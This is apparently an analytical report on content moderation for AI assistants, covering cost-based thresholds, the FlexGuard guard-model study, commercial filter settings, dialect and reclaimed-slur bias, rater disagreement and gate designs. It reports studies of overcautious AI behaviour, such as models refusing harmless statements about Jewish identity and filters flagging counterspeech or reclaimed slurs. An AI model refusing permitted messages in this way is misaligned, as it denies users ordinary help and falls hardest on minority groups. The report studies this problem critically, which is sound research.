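With 90 hostile messages and a penalty of 1 for each false alarm and 4 for each miss, the 496 false alarms and 9 misses give a total penalty of 496 + 36 = 532. A system that never acted would miss all 90, for a penalty of 360, so the operator would be better off without the gate. The threshold rule gives the same result, because the flagged messages have an average probability of 14% of being hostile, which is below the threshold of 20%.

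The detector may still be useful with a higher threshold. Suppose it then catches only 60% of the hostile messages but wrongly flags just 0.5% of the harmless ones. It makes 50 false alarms and 36 misses. Since each miss counts as much as four false alarms, the weighted total is 50 + 144 = 194. This is the lowest total of these options, even though the detector misses four in ten hostile messages.

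The lower threshold avoids 27 of those misses but adds 446 false alarms. It makes sense if a miss is more than about 16.5 times as bad as a false alarm (446 / 27), as it might be when a message calls for violence. It also makes sense if a flag only sends the message to a slower model for a second check. If that model cleared 95% of the false flags and kept 90% of the correct ones, 73 hostile and 25 harmless messages would remain flagged, and precision would rise to about 75%. Real gains would probably be smaller, because two models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

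### A test with three standards

An operator may also change what it counts as harmful. *FlexGuard* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how well guard models perform after such changes. Its test set, FlexBench, contains 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 assistant replies, all in English. The prompts come from public datasets, including 769 from ToxicChat, and cover seven categories of harm. Only 282 of the prompts fall under hate, harassment and discrimination.

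Each item belongs to one of five severity tiers: benign, low, moderate, high or extreme. Half the items are benign, and the rest are split equally among the other four tiers. Ding and colleagues set the threshold between harmless and harmful at three different points.

| Standard | Harmless tiers | Harmful tiers | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Benign | Low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% |
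| Moderate | Benign, low | Moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% |
| Loose | Benign, low, moderate | High, extreme | 25% |

To give existing guard models a fair chance, the researchers chose a separate threshold for each model and standard, using 400 other examples. General-purpose models such as GPT-5 received written instructions instead of a threshold. The table gives F1 scores on user prompts. The last column is the drop from a model's best score to its worst, as a percentage of the best.

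| Model | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 78.8 | 74.4 | 59.2 | 24.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 19.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 | 19.0% |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 8.5% |
| Doubao-1.8 | 78.1 | 79.9 | 73.8 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 66.1 | 6.6% |

The paper's text gives BingoGuard's fall as 15.7%, but its scores work out at 16.5%.

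Ding and colleagues conclude that guard models built for a yes-or-no decision are unreliable when strictness changes, even with a new threshold. The models' F1 scores do fall, but probably in good part because harmful prompts are rarer under some standards. A detector that always catches 80% of harmful prompts and wrongly flags 15% of harmless ones has an F1 of 82 when half the prompts are harmful and 71 when a quarter are, a fall of 13% even though the detector is equally good in both cases. A comparison with the same share of harmful items under each standard would have been more informative.

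A threshold can also work badly when the harmfulness score contains little information. Under the strict standard, Llama Guard 3 has an F1 of 66.67, which is exactly what a system gets by flagging everything when half the items are harmful. Its best threshold was probably one that flagged every prompt.

GPT-5's result is weak evidence about written instructions. Ding and colleagues print identical strict and moderate instructions for user prompts, so the difference between those two scores can't come from the instructions. The instructions also focus on whether a text gives usable steps for wrongdoing, which is a poor test for a bigoted statement like (b), that people from a certain country are stupid.

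### How FlexGuard learns its score

Ding and colleagues' own guard model, FlexGuard, gives each message a category and a score from 0 to 100. The score is meant to measure severity, so an operator can change how strict the moderation is by moving the threshold. The researchers trained FlexGuard in four stages, starting from Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model.

1. A larger model, Doubao-1.6-Pro, scored examples from two public datasets and explained its scores. Its instructions divide the scale into five bands of 20 points, one for each tier. They also suggest a type of reply for each band, from answering normally to refusing.
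2. The researchers adjusted each score to fit the dataset's original label. They compressed the scores of "safe" examples into the range 0 to 40 and those of "unsafe" examples into 30 to 100. A raw score of 70 becomes 28 if the label is "safe" and 79 if it is "unsafe".
3. They trained FlexGuard to imitate the explanations and adjusted scores.
4. They improved it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and training makes the better ones more likely. An answer earned 1 point for the right category and lost 1 for a wrong one. It also earned up to 2 points for an accurate score and lost up to 2 for a very inaccurate one.

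For example, if the target is 80 and FlexGuard outputs 60 with the right category, it earns 2 − 4 × 20/80 = 1 point for the score and 1 for the category, for a total of 2 out of a possible 3. Without the points for accurate scores, average F1 on user prompts was 69.7, compared with 81.8 for the full method.

The adjustment in stage 2, which Ding and colleagues call "calibration", doesn't make the score a probability, so an operator can't apply the cost rule to the score.

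The default thresholds follow the bands, at 20 for the strict standard, 40 for moderate and 60 for loose. An operator with no preference can use 40. The scoring instructions for replies give some idea of what each threshold would block. A claim that people from a certain place are unreliable should score 45 to 50, so a similar message such as (b) would probably pass only under the loose standard. A call to eliminate a group should score at least 95, which is above all three thresholds. A complaint that the service is "very disappointing" should score 25 to 30, so an operator using the strict threshold could block polite but unhappy customers.

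An operator with labelled examples can instead choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 on them. The table shows FlexGuard's results with both methods on user prompts.

| Threshold | Strict | Moderate | Loose | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 8.3% |
| Chosen from examples | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 6.8% |

With thresholds chosen from examples, FlexGuard had the highest F1 under every standard. On prompts it averaged 81.8, compared with 77.3 for Doubao-1.8, the next best. Its lead on replies was smaller, at 80.3 to GPT-5's 77.4. However, FlexGuard's scores were not unusually steady across standards. DeepSeek-R1's scores on prompts fell slightly less, and with the default thresholds FlexGuard's fell more than Doubao-1.8's.

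On five older test sets with ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels, FlexGuard averaged 84.0 for user prompts, the same as Qwen3Guard in its loose mode and just below BingoGuard's 84.4. On ToxicChat's real chatbot messages, FlexGuard scored 74.4, while Qwen3Guard scored 81.3 in loose mode and 63.8 in strict mode. Qwen3Guard's strictness setting therefore made a larger difference on ToxicChat than the choice between FlexGuard and Qwen3Guard.

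Choosing a threshold by F1 also implicitly assumes how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. F1 is twice the number of correct flags, divided by the number of flags plus the number of harmful messages. Flagging one more message that has probability *p* of being harmful adds an average of 2*p* to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if 2*p* is greater than the current F1. The best threshold for F1 is therefore half the maximum F1. If the maximum is 0.84, the threshold is a probability of 0.42. The cost rule gives the same threshold when a miss is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm. An operator that considers a miss four times as bad should instead choose the threshold that minimizes total cost.

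Another limit on these results is that FlexGuard learned from scores that often differed from human judgment. When people labelled 1,000 training examples from scratch, Doubao-1.6-Pro agreed with them on 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of replies. The adjustment in stage 2 raised agreement on prompts to 72.1%. Two other candidates, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, agreed with people on only 55.6% and 51.8% of prompts before adjustment.

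The test labels also began with a language model, which proposed a category and tier for each item. Two people checked the proposal, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. This let each person label 90 items an hour instead of 25, but people who see a suggested answer first may accept it too easily. If so, a guard model trained on a language model's scores would have an advantage in the test. The paper gives the same two figures, 69.9% and 63.2%, for model and human agreement on the test items.

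FlexGuard also has to write out eight steps of reasoning before it gives a score, which makes it slower than a guard model that answers in one word. Ding and colleagues don't report results by category, so FlexGuard's accuracy on abusive language alone is unknown.

### Settings in commercial products

Most operators choose a threshold from a short menu. The table compares three large services that developers use to build assistants.

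| Service | Levels on offer | Default | Type of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | Block low severity and above, medium and above, or high only | Medium and above | Severity |
| Gemini API | Off, or block high probability only, medium and above, or low and above | Off for Gemini 2.5 and later models | Probability |
| Amazon Bedrock | None, low, medium or high filter strength | None set in the API | Probability |

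**Azure OpenAI.** Azure applies its medium threshold to hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, in both users' prompts and the model's replies. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, customers can change the threshold separately for each category, and separately for prompts and replies. They need Microsoft's approval to turn a filter off or to have it label content without blocking it.

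**Gemini API.** Google's *Safety settings* lists four choices, "Off", "Block few", "Block some" and "Block most", with separate filters for harassment and hate speech. The filters are off by default because, according to Google, its models are already safe enough for most uses. Even with the filters off, the model can still refuse on its own. An earlier version of the documentation gave a stricter default, which blocked content with a medium or higher probability of being harmful. A developer who relied on that default and later moved to a newer model could have lost the filter without changing a setting.

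Google also sells the same models through its cloud platform, where each category gets a probability score and a severity score. By default, the system blocks a reply if either score reaches the threshold, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*. Using both scores would help with a severe text that the classifier is unsure about. But the platform's web console uses probability alone, and Google Cloud's *SafetySetting*, a reference page that the company no longer updates, gives probability as the default. The filters are off by default on the cloud platform too.

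**Amazon Bedrock.** Bedrock's four filter strengths depend on how confident the classifier is that a text is harmful. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that low strength blocks only high-confidence cases, medium also blocks medium-confidence cases, and high also blocks low-confidence cases. AWS's *GuardrailContentFilterConfig* specifies that developers who set up a filter through the programming interface must choose a strength for prompts and a strength for replies, so there is no default. The web console does seem to have a default, which Turbot's *Policy*, from a company that makes cloud-management software, gives as medium for hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct.

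The word "medium" therefore has different effects on Azure and Bedrock. Microsoft's example of low severity is "I hate you! You are so stupid.", which passes Azure's default filter. Bedrock's classifier would probably label this an insult with high confidence, and Bedrock would then block it even at low strength. A developer who moves an assistant from Azure to Bedrock and keeps the "medium" setting could start blocking users like the one in (a). AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* describes separate filters for hate and insults, so the developer could turn off the insults filter for prompts and keep the one for hate.

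"High" is the strictest setting on Bedrock, but on Azure it blocks the least. Microsoft has confused the settings in its own documentation. In one table, it calls the low threshold the "least restrictive setting", although the table shows that this threshold flags the most content. Elsewhere, Microsoft advises customers to start with restrictive settings by choosing "higher severity thresholds", which would let more through. Developers should send a few test messages through the filter instead of relying on the setting names.

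Bedrock has a detect mode, which reports what the filter would have blocked without blocking it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* suggests using it to study false positives and negatives before launch. It could also supply messages for the labelled sample that an operator needs to weigh these errors against each other. Google doesn't change the Gemini filters on its cloud platform for a model it has already released, which makes it easier to keep a threshold once it works.

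### One standard or the operator's choice

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all let operators choose how strict to be, within limits. Ding and colleagues support this approach because platforms have different rules. X, for example, allows labelled adult content that some Reddit communities restrict.

The cost rule is a more general reason to let operators choose the threshold. The same mistake has different consequences in a homework helper for children than in a tool for researchers who study hate speech. With one threshold for both, either the children see too much abuse or the researchers can't do their work.

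But an operator doesn't bear all the harm from its mistakes, which is a good reason for a fixed standard. Suppose a miss does 4 units of harm, and 3 of them fall on people outside the chat, such as the targets of bigoted jokes that a user posts on a forum. If the operator counts only the 1 unit it bears itself, it will set the threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.2, and the extra misses will harm other people. A fixed standard would prevent this and also protect users from operators who misread "high" and "low".

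Supporters of operator choice can reply that a provider worried about bad publicity may set the standard too strictly, and that its mistakes affect every product. If the standard blocked the worker in (c), who quotes a slur to report a supervisor, no operator could correct the mistake.

The best answer to this is for the provider to fix only a minimum, such as blocking calls for violence everywhere, and let operators decide about milder content. This makes sense because few products have a good reason to help with (e), while a reasonable operator could ignore (a) or object to it. The three services differ in how close they come to this approach. Azure's customers need approval to stop blocking high-severity hate. Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children, but developers can turn off its hate and harassment filters. Bedrock's customers can set the strength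 of the hate filter to "none".

A minimum doesn't protect users from operators who are too strict. Ding and colleagues warn that people could use an adjustable filter for censorship, and a company could set a low threshold to keep complaints out of its customer-service chat. The minimum also needs exceptions, because a firm that uses an assistant to review reported posts regularly has to give it posts that call for violence. Azure's approval process could serve such firms, but only "managed customers" may apply for full control of the filters, and Microsoft isn't currently accepting new ones.

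## Dialect, reclaimed words and disagreement among raters

A threshold that causes few false alarms overall can still be unfair to some users. Suppose a system wrongly flags 2% of the 900 harmless messages that most users send and 20% of the 100 that a smaller group sends. The smaller group gets 20 of the 38 false alarms, but an operator who measures only the overall rate of 3.8% won't notice the difference between the groups.

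### Why harmless messages get high scores

Words that name a group, such as "gay" or "Muslim", can raise a score by themselves. Dixon and colleagues explained why in 2018, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. These words appear unusually often in abusive training comments, so a classifier learns to treat them as signs of abuse. If 80 of the 100 training comments that contain "gay" are abusive, a classifier can do well in training by giving every comment with that word a high score. Dixon and colleagues proposed testing for the problem with artificial sentences that differ only in the group they name.

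Dialect can bias toxicity scores. In 2019 Sap and colleagues studied tweets in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak. In widely used datasets, features of the dialect were correlated with raters' toxicity labels, and models trained on those labels were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told raters which dialect a tweet was probably in, the raters became less likely to label it offensive. Part of the models' error therefore came from training on labels by people who had misread the dialect. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five different Twitter datasets.

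Detectors often flag harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. HateCheck, a set of test sentences from 2021, includes harmless sentences with reclaimed words, such as "We fought hard for queer rights." The four detectors in the original study classified only about 18% to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs correctly, but made almost no mistakes on harmless profanity. Sabadin and colleagues suggest that training data contain plenty of friendly swearing but few friendly uses of slurs. If so, a detector is more likely to flag message (f), where a user proudly applies a reclaimed word to themselves, than a message where a user swears at a printer.

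A victim's report, like the worker's in message (c), can look like an attack because it mentions the attacker's slur. The closest evidence comes from tests on counterspeech.

### Whether newer systems still make these errors

Commercial services were still making these errors in 2024, when *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested Perspective and tools from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. In one experiment, most minority names raised a message's score when they replaced the name of a majority group. Terms for gay people raised it by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to move a harmless message from 0.6 past a threshold of 0.8. OpenAI's tool seemed the least biased. Google's flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 that were harmless.

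Hartmann and colleagues also read a sample of the false alarms to find their causes. In 15% of OpenAI's false alarms and 27% of Microsoft's, the sentence was neutral and only the group's name had raised the score. For OpenAI, reclaimed words accounted for another 10% and dialect for 7%.

General-purpose language models vary widely in how often they flag harmless statements about groups. Hu tested six models on about 100 such statements. OLMo-2-7B flagged 1% of them, Gemma-2-9B 33%, Mistral-7B 61% and Llama-3.1-8B 94%. Mistral and Llama both flagged a sentence in which someone described coming out to their parents as hard but freeing.

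Not all of these rates are evidence of bias against groups. Llama flagged 85% of harmless items on all subjects, so most of its 94% comes from flagging nearly everything. Its false alarms also depended on the prompt, falling from 97% to 33% on another test set when Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". Mistral's result is better evidence of a problem with group names, because Mistral flagged only 40% of harmless items overall. OLMo flagged only 1%, but it also missed 72% of the toxic statements about groups, so its low rate isn't a success.

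The same problem appears in assistants' replies. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" because a reply might seem discriminatory. The models were also more likely to go along with attacks on disabled people than with attacks on prominent racial and religious groups, so the groups with the most mistaken refusals are not always the ones with the most missed attacks.

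The most detailed recent test of guard models is by Sabadin and colleagues, who ran five detectors on HateCheck and its versions in ten other languages. The harmless sentences were chosen to resemble hate and include neutral mentions of groups, counterspeech and, in English, reclaimed slurs. The hateful sentences contain no slurs, swearing or open insults. The table gives the results for English and Arabic.

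| Detector | English: harmless flagged | English: hate missed | Arabic: harmless flagged | Arabic: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3% | 15.0% | 43.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

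The larger Qwen3Guard is clearly better than the smaller one in English, but it misses even more hate in Arabic. PolyGuard catches almost all the English hate but also flags most of the harmless sentences. The smaller Qwen3Guard flagged about 65% of counterspeech and 52% of reclaimed slurs, so it may wrongly flag messages (c) and (f).

Ordinary traffic contains far fewer sentences this difficult, so an operator's own false alarm rate should be much lower. The three guard models are also designed to judge requests to an assistant, not to moderate hate speech. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which develops harm detectors, and they declare an interest in the view that existing detectors rely too much on wording. But native speakers had little trouble with most of the sentences, so the test isn't impossibly hard.

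There is less recent evidence on dialect. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used classifier, gave African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as those for standard American English, and "identity hate" scores 8.8 times as high. Toxic-bert is older than today's guard models, which may do better.

Some of the gap may remain, though, because false alarms in training filters leave the next model with fewer harmless examples to learn from. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which African American English made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, partly because automatic quality and toxicity filters remove it. Filters can remove queer slang in the same way. *SLAyiNG* (2025) presents a dataset of harmless examples of such slang. The hate-speech filter for Dolma, a collection of text for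 training language models, classified 7.8% of the examples as toxic, and another detector, HateBERT, classified 31.2% as toxic.

Chance and Chang had eight models, most of them from 2024, judge whether slurs in posts were reclaimed, and compared the results with the majority vote of raters from the communities concerned. Agreement was low (Cohen's kappa between −0.10 and 0.30), and lowest for the n-word. About 59% of the posts used a slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt.

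Definitions helped some models but made others, such as Llama 3, perform worse. ShieldGemma improved when Chance and Chang added a sentence to its policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation, but its scores for derogatory posts also fell, which makes it more likely to miss them.

An operator can run a similar test on its own users' messages, but should expect some difference between groups by chance. In a simulation by Sabadin and colleagues, ten groups had the same true error rate of 10%, but with 100 messages from each, the highest and lowest measured rates differed by 9.2 percentage points on average. An operator needs about 200 messages per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group whose error rate is 10 points higher.

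### Letting users adjust the filter

Whether a slur is reclaimed often depends on who is speaking, which a detector may not know. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes a system that estimates from a tweet and its author's profile whether the author is LGBTQ+, and uses the estimate to help detect reclaimed slurs. In Italian and Spanish, it did about as well as a strong model that made no such estimate, so an operator using it would be inferring a sensitive personal trait for no clear gain.

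The proposal in *Recourse for Reclamation* is to let users decide. The adjustable filter in Chien and colleagues' chatbot works as follows:

1. The chatbot drafts a reply, and Perspective scores each two- and three-word phrase in it.
2. If the highest score is below 0.35, the user sees the reply. If it is 0.7 or higher, the filter blocks the reply.
3. Between those scores, the system names the suspect phrases and asks whether the user wants to see the reply.
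4. If the user agrees, the system shows it and asks whether to filter similar replies in future. The user can also put off that decision. If the user declines to see the reply, the system filters the phrase for the rest of the session.

Thirty volunteers from Google DeepMind tried the system, and the researchers analysed data from the 27 who passed an attention check. Each volunteer talked about "identity" with two chatbots in random order, for up to ten minutes each. One was the adjustable chatbot, and the other was a version that replaced every reply scoring above 0.35 with "I don't know".

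The participants mostly liked having the choice. They asked to see the reply every time the system offered it, and they chose to change the filter on 68% of the follow-up questions. The filter triggered 2.4 times per conversation, compared with 4.8 in the fixed version. The adjustable chatbot also scored higher for usability (66.8 out of 100, against 58.9). Participants complained that the "I don't know" replies left them feeling "stonewalled". One participant discussed mostly social class, because questions about race and LGBT rights kept producing that reply.

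On a five-point scale, users' agreement that the chatbot let them modify its responses was 0.81 points lower for the adjustable version. Chien and colleagues suggest that the setting raised expectations it didn't meet. This is plausible, because unblocking a phrase changes nothing else about the reply.

The pilot provides little evidence about the people the proposal is meant to help. The volunteers came from internal groups interested in responsible AI and the social effects of technology, and the researchers didn't ask about their race, gender or sexuality. The design also makes users correct the filter's mistakes, so the people it misjudges most would have to make the most corrections.

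One objection is that abusers would use the same setting. Someone who wants the bigoted jokes in message (d) would allow every slur. Chien and colleagues' fixed upper threshold partly addresses this, but politely worded bigotry could score below it.

A better answer is for the setting to allow particular words without changing the rules about requests. The assistant would then recommend films to the user in (f) and still refuse (d), which contains no slurs. To help with (f), the setting would have to apply to users' own messages as well as to the replies.

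In a private chat, an abuser who unblocks a slur gains little beyond seeing a word they already know. In a group chat or a game, other people would see it too, so each person's setting should affect only what that person sees. With these limits, the objection is fairly weak, though it remains strong against any setting that turns off the whole gate.

### What 50% agreement means

Operators still need a shared score for users who haven't chosen individual settings. That score usually depends on raters, who disagree with each other. If half of them call a message harmful, it could be that everyone considers it mildly harmful or that half the people consider it seriously harmful.

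Suppose ten raters score two messages from 0 (harmless) to 4 (very harmful), and a score of 2 or more counts as harmful. The first message gets five 1s and five 2s, and the second gets five 0s and five 4s. Yes-or-no labels would hide this difference, because half the raters count each message as harmful. The first is a borderline case where either decision does little damage. For the second, the operator needs to know who gave the 4s and why. Asking the same raters again would also help distinguish real disagreement from uncertainty, because if many change their answers, they were probably unsure.

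A third possibility is that raters are imagining different speakers. Chance and colleagues asked raters from the communities concerned whether they would report a post containing a slur, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author was an outsider. For the n-word, the share of raters who would report a post differed from Perspective's score by an average of 0.42 when they assumed a Black author, but by only 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective was in effect scoring every author as an outsider. A 50% score for such a post may mean only that the raters didn't know whether the author belonged to the group, which the user in (f) makes clear by writing "I'm a proud".

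Raters from the same community don't necessarily agree either. On whether a slur was reclaimed, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.05 to 0.18, not far above chance. Two raters disagreed about a post that mentioned a "lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Only 21 people took part, but the result suggests that recruiting raters from the right group won't produce one correct answer. It also makes Chance and Chang's low kappa values harder to interpret, because they used majority votes from the same raters, and a model can't agree closely with labels that might have been different with a few other raters.

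Raters' racial identity seems to make little difference to how they respond to a comment's meaning. In May 2026 Ostrowicki and Plisiecki analysed 44,813 ratings of comments about people of colour from the Berkeley hate-speech data. They converted each comment into numbers that represent its meaning, then tested whether the link between meaning and hate score differed between white raters and raters of colour. It did, but the difference explained only 1.9% of the variation left after accounting for the comments' meaning and the groups' average scores, which is less than 1% of all the variation in scores. White raters responded somewhat more to explicit hostility, such as words about attacks and disease. Raters of colour responded more to comments that depend on context, including arguments in Spanish within a community.

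Ostrowicki and Plisiecki warn against treating these themes as group traits. When they repeated the analysis with a different way of representing words, the overall difference remained but the themes changed. A split between white people and everyone else also hides large differences within each group. They add that nobody should use the findings to describe individual raters or to argue against diverse panels. They treated each rating as independent, although most raters scored many comments, so the statistical evidence is probably weaker than it looks.

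Raters' beliefs may affect their ratings more than their race does. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sap and others in which raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call African American English toxic. A racially balanced panel could still contain many such raters.

### Three ways to combine ten ratings

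Statistical corrections such as the Rasch model can adjust for raters who are strict about everything, but not for a real disagreement about one word, so the developer still has to decide how to combine the ratings. Suppose ten people rate message (f) on the same scale from 0 to 4. The six from outside the community that reclaimed the word give it 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 0, and the four members give it 0, 0, 0 and 3.

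| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 16 points / 10 raters | 1.6, slightly below the harmful range |
| Majority vote | 6 of 10 gave 2 or more | Harmful |
| Separate groups | 13 / 6 and 3 / 4 | 2.2 for outsiders, 0.8 for members |

Averaging uses every severity rating but hides disagreement between raters. An average of 1.6 suggests a borderline message, even though four raters saw no harm and four gave it a 3. Averaging works best when the ratings are close together.

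A majority vote gives a clear label that is easy to explain, but the label can depend on who is on the panel. Five of the six outsiders and one of the four members called the message harmful. If each group voted in the same proportions, a panel of four outsiders and six members would cast an average of 4 × 5/6 + 6 × 1/4 ≈ 4.8 votes for "harmful", just short of half, so the label would probably change from harmful to harmless.

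Modelling the groups separately shows where they disagree, but it needs many more raters. If one of four raters from a community votes "harmful", the true share of community members who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 70%. A group average also hides disagreement within the group, which Chance and colleagues found to be large. Some researchers avoid this by modelling each rater from their past answers.

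With separate scores, the operator must also decide whose judgment counts, which depends on who could be harmed. In a private chat, only the user who wrote (f) reads it, so the outsiders' objections are a poor reason to refuse. In a group chat, other readers' reactions matter more. For an insult to a nationality like (b), the ratings of the people it targets have the best claim to extra weight, particularly if they find it much worse than outsiders do. Developers should therefore keep the individual ratings with any combined label, so operators with different audiences can combine them differently.

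## How a score controls the reply

An operator with a harm score it trusts still needs a gate, which uses the score to choose a reply. The operator can put the gate in front of the assistant, beside it or inside it. The position determines what information the gate can use.

### Four designs

| Design | Information available | Delay | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter before the assistant | The user's message, sometimes with earlier ones | The guard model's processing time | A harmless user gets a fixed refusal |
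| Score beside the answer | The user's message and the finished reply | The operator has to hold the reply back until the scores arrive | The operator shows the reply first, or ignores the scores |
| Label given to the assistant | The whole conversation and the label | The guard model's processing time | The assistant follows a wrong label or disregards a right one |
| The assistant's own judgement | The whole conversation and the operator's instructions | Little or none | Similar messages get different replies |

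A filter stops a message before the assistant reads it, and the user gets a prepared text instead. Azure's and Bedrock's prompt filters work this way. A developer can also build a filter with OpenAI's standalone moderation service, which scores text without generating a reply. Blocking saves computation because the assistant doesn't process blocked messages, but harmless messages also have to wait for the guard model. With a slow method such as the xList-Hate checklist, the wait can exceed a second. An operator can hide most of the wait by starting the assistant at the same time and discarding its draft if the score is too high.

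A filter's main weakness is that it has no information about what the assistant would have written. It may refuse the worker in (c), who quotes a supervisor's slur, even though the assistant could have helped, and it may let through the polite request for bigoted jokes in (d).

*Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), by Xu, Ju and colleagues, then at Facebook, describes a filter with a fixed reply for social chatbots. A safety classifier checked each user message and each reply the chatbot drafted. If it flagged either one, the chatbot dropped its draft and offered to talk about something else, with a topic picked at random from a list of safe ones. The researchers also trained a chatbot to change the subject by itself, without a separate classifier during the chat. A random change of subject does little damage in small talk, where the user has no task to finish, but the worker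 in (c) does have one and would probably find it insulting.

### Scores beside the answer

In its current documentation, OpenAI describes a way to get moderation scores in the same request as the reply. The developer receives one set of scores for the user's message and another for the assistant's reply. The model generates its reply whatever the scores are, so a high score for a hateful message has no effect unless the developer's own code acts on it.

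Scoring both the user's message and the reply helps with two of the hardest examples. In (c), the slur may raise the message's score, but a helpful answer about reporting a supervisor should score low, so the gate can show it. In (d), the request may score low, but a reply containing ten demeaning jokes should score high, so the gate can block it.

The reply's score can also be misleading. OpenAI warns that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content. If the assistant declines (d) and explains where the stereotype about greed comes from, its reply could be flagged, and a gate that blocks every flagged reply would replace a good answer with a worse one.

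Timing is a bigger problem. Most assistants stream their replies, showing users the words as the model produces them, but the scores arrive only after the model has finished. If a reply takes eight seconds to generate, the operator can either let the user read it unchecked or show nothing for eight seconds.

The developer also needs a plan for failures, because OpenAI's service can return an error instead of a score. The company's sample code stops the program when that happens, so a product that copied it would give users no reply while the scoring service was down. The product could instead let messages through unscored, which is more sensible for most products if the assistant can refuse harmful requests on its own.

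### Labels that guide the assistant

An operator can pass the score or a label to the assistant to shape its reply, instead of blocking anything. The best-known early example is *ProsocialDialog* by Kim, Yu and colleagues (2022), a dataset of about 58,000 conversations in which one speaker says something problematic and the other responds constructively. Its labels run from "casual" through "possibly needs caution", "probably needs caution" and "needs caution" to "needs intervention", which covers situations such as a medical emergency or imminent danger. The "possibly" and "probably" labels reflect disagreement among raters, so the scale combines the probability of a problem with its severity.

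The researchers used the dataset to train two models that work in sequence:

1. Canary reads the conversation and produces a safety label, together with relevant social norms in plain words.
2. Prost reads the conversation and the norms, and writes a reply based on them.

For message (b), the claim that people from a certain country are stupid, Canary might produce "needs caution" and the norm "It's wrong to judge people by their nationality." Prost could then disagree with the user and give a reason. This is clearly more useful than a score of 0.8 alone, which doesn't indicate what is wrong with the message. But if Canary attached the same norm to a user's complaint about such a remark, Prost might lecture the victim.

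A label can also determine which model writes the reply. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT used a router in 2025 to send sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models that reason before answering. That October, OpenAI began sending them to an updated version of the faster GPT-5 Instant instead, because it now handled them as well as the reasoning models did. An operator could route hostile messages the same way.

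General-purpose assistants have mostly replaced both early systems. Guard models now do the work of Xu and colleagues' classifier, usually with more categories. Developers write the norms down and train the assistant on them, so they no longer need a second model to supply a norm for each message. Replies written for the situation have largely replaced the fixed change of subject, although cloud filters still use prepared texts. In September 2025 OpenAI changed the refusal style in its written norms to "safe completion", which it expected to make replies more helpful and more transparent about safety limits.

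### Judgement and layers

An assistant that relies on its own judgement can consider the whole conversation. It can detect that the user in (a) is angry about a wrong date, correct the date and ignore the swearing. No guard model has to run first, so any extra delay comes from the assistant's own reasoning. But a persistent user may talk the assistant into a different decision, which is harder to do with a fixed filter.

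Many products combine these designs, which reduces misses but adds false alarms. Suppose a filter misses 40% of harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones, and the assistant behind it wrongly answers 10% of the harmful messages it receives and wrongly refuses 1% of the harmless ones. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of harmful messages get a harmful answer (0.40 × 0.10). About 1.5% of harmless messages are blocked or refused, three times the filter's rate. In practice the two will miss some of the same messages, so more than 4% will probably get through.

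### Written norms on abusive and hateful users

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 27, 2025) describes how the company's models should behave and ranks instructions by authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them. Next come instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then from developers, then from users. Guidelines come last, and context alone is enough to override them.

The default policy against abuse ranks low enough that a user's request can override it. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the model should generally comply when a user asks it to "roast" them. A gate that blocks every insulting reply would break this rule. The 2025 version includes a separate instruction to avoid hateful content aimed at protected groups, which is consistent with refusing (d).

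Several other norms in the 2025 version bear on the choice of reply:

- *Violent statements without a request.* To a user who says they want to shoot someone, the model should offer to help and suggest talking to someone they trust or seeking professional support. OpenAI marks a bare refusal as having "minor issues" and an offer of advice on getting a gun as a violation.
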